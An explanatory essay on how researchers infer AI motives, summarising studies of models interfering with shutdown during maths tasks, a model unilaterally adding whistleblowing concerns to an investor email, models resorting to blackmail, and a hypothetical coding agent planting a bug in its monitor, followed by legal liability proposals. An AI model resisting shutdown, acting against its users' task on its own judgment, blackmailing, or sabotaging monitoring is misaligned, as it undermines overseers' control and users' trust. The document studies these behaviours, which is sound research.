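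### Clearing up the instructions

People now also attribute motives to AI systems outside the laboratory. In August 2026, investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, named a primary motive for the AI agents in a security incident. Several studies show how researchers can test such claims by changing the circumstances, as one could to find out which of several reasons leads a person to give money.

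Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines why models sometimes resist being shut down. In an earlier experiment, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems, then told them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which suggested a wish to survive, but they also had conflicting instructions, because a model that shut down could not finish its task. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point with a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also learns that another is better. The model may waver between the two, and nobody would be alarmed.

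The DeepMind team repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each of several versions of the instructions 1,000 times. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately requested the next problem, so even saving its work first counted as not complying.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
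| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down, but only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The last row is good evidence that the model was trying to finish the maths, because a survival motive would have given it the same reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. The clarified instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

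The third row is harder to interpret because the new wording also included an instruction to keep requesting problems. The team had noticed that the model sometimes stopped making requests, apparently as a way of accepting a shutdown. Explaining how to comply may therefore account for some of the rise from 84% to 100%.

The threat in the fourth row is also a weak test for a mild wish to survive. The team added it only to the clearest instructions, which may have been strong enough to hide a weaker motive. If they had added it to the second version, where compliance was 84%, a small effect might have shown. The model also may not have taken the threat seriously. Its written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, including in 89% of the failures under the second version. Google DeepMind accepts that the results do not rule out a mild preference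 for survival.

A critic replied in the comments that the model may have worked out that staying on is useful for many goals, but given more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers answered that staying on to finish a particular task is different from valuing survival in general. The motives do differ, but someone who intends an end usually intends the means as well, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths would still be resisting on purpose, if it intends anything. The critic worries that almost any long task gives an agent the same reason to resist.

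### Removing one motive at a time

In another study, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson looked at a case with several possible motives. They asked Kimi K2.5, a language model from China, to improve an email seeking investment for a company. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding concerns to the email. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, it never did so.

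The model might have objected to the surveillance on ethical grounds, or wanted to protect the investors or avoid breaking the law. Aditya and Gerson changed the files and instructions to remove these motives one by one. Removing the ethical material lowered the rate to 35%. Removing either the concern for investors or the legal concern lowered it by only about ten percentage points, and removing concern for the company's own interests made almost no difference. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once other motives were gone, so testing one motive at a time would have missed this effect.

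Aditya and Gerson also kept the content the same and changed who would receive the email. The model disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88% of runs, but to a reporter in 29%, a regulator in 23% and landlords in 11%. They conclude that it mattered whether the recipient had money at stake. The board could also have done something about the surveillance, so its high figure could reflect either its financial stake or its ability to act. The regulator's low figure is better evidence for their conclusion, because a regulator could act on the information but had not invested anything.

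Aditya and Gerson point out that it is still hard to know what a change to the prompt changes. Taking out the ethical material might also make the company look like a safer investment, in which case concern for investors would explain some of the drop from 65% to 35%.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Propensity Inference*. They also work at the UK AI Security Institute. Summerfield and colleagues had criticised an earlier paper by Järviniemi for calling a model's deception "spontaneous". The new study varied 12 features independently in 11 scenarios and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six of the features, such as a threat to replace the model, should matter to an agent pursuing a goal strategically. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text.

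Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid what they call circular analysis. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. If the scenario includes a threat and the researchers then remove it, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no influence, because they chose that version for its high rate of misbehaviour. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

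Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where there was a clear effect. But it made little difference whether the misbehaviour could achieve anything. An agent that acts to bring about a result should be sensitive to this, so the finding is some evidence that the models were responding to prominent details of the story rather than to consequences. The researchers add that they often mentioned this feature less prominently than the threats and conflicts, and don't know whether the models registered it.

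### Comparing the reasoning with the act

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can compare that reasoning with what changes the models' behaviour. Kimi K2.5 cited many motives at once for its whistleblowing. The ethical material had the largest effect on its behaviour, but ethics was not the motive it cited most often.

*Thought Branches* (2025) tests written reasons more directly, using a scenario in which four models could resort to blackmail. It removes a sentence from a model's reasoning and lets the model continue from there, to see whether the idea returns and whether the decision changes. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. They had a negligible effect on the decision, about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no change in the probabilities. Sentences that formed a plan had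 more influence. These results don't rule out a motive that influences a model without appearing in its reasoning, because deleting a sentence would not remove such a motive.

A model's justification can also depend on who seems to have acted. A commenter on *Why Did My Model Do That?* points to another of the paper's experiments, in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. The model called this legitimate 80% of the time when the researchers asked about it in the same conversation, but never when they showed it the whole record and it judged as an outsider. This difference is a good reason not to treat the justification as evidence of why the model read the file, just as its answer to "Did you mean to?" is not enough by itself. The commenter goes too far, though, in doubting that the model has a fixed motive for researchers to discover, since people also excuse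 in themselves what they condemn in others.

### Is a useful description enough?

Smith and colleagues don't think we should stop talking about what models believe and want. Like Daniel Dennett, they judge such descriptions by how well they predict behaviour. A programmer may say that a model is confused because it thinks she is using a different software tool. When she corrects this in the prompt, the model's next answer is often better. If the description works, she seems to have little to gain by avoiding it.

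This is a good defence of ordinary talk about goals, but a description that predicts well in familiar conditions can fail in the ones that matter. "It wants to survive" and "it wants to finish the task" both predict that Gemini will resist a shutdown halfway through its maths. Only the second predicts that it will comply after the last answer. The choice of description also affects how to respond. Aditya and Gerson imagine a coding agent that puts a bug in the program meant to monitor it. If the agent was confused, clearer instructions may be enough, but if it was scheming, they would not be.

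### Judging without asking about intention

Courts may have to decide who pays for harm caused by an AI program long before anyone settles whether the program has intentions. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts should not have to settle that question. Much of the law makes liability depend on what someone intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin think current AI programs have no intentions in the way humans do, so these rules could leave nobody liable for harm a program causes.

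They would use two methods that the law already applies to people and companies. Where a rule requires an intention, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Otherwise, courts would apply an objective standard, such as the reasonable care that negligence law requires. In both cases, the people and companies that design, train or use the program would be responsible. A company could not lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

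For AI, the presumption would abolish the distinction between intended results and foreseen side effects. If a program ran the chairman's company and started the same profitable but polluting project, the law would treat it as intending the pollution. Ayres and Balkin offer this as a rule for allocating costs, though it would be a poor description of a person's mind. They argue that, to protect human freedom, the law often makes liability depend on what a person actually intended or knew, and that a program has no such freedom to protect. Without that protection, for example, people might keep quiet about public figures for fear that an honest mistake would make them liable.

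Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose instead that courts use a list of factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments on whether AI agents persist in their goals. Courts that relied on such evidence would have the same problems interpreting it that arise with the shutdown and whistleblowing studies. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids most of these problems, and their argument about freedom would still have force if some programs turned out to have simple intentions.

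Defamation shows how Ayres and Balkin's proposal would work. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that makes little sense for a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin would treat the chatbot like a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such answers, for example by testing it and filtering its output. Users' intentions would still count. If someone writes a prompt to get damaging claims about a public figure, whether or not they are true, and publishes the result, the law should treat that person as having acted with malice.
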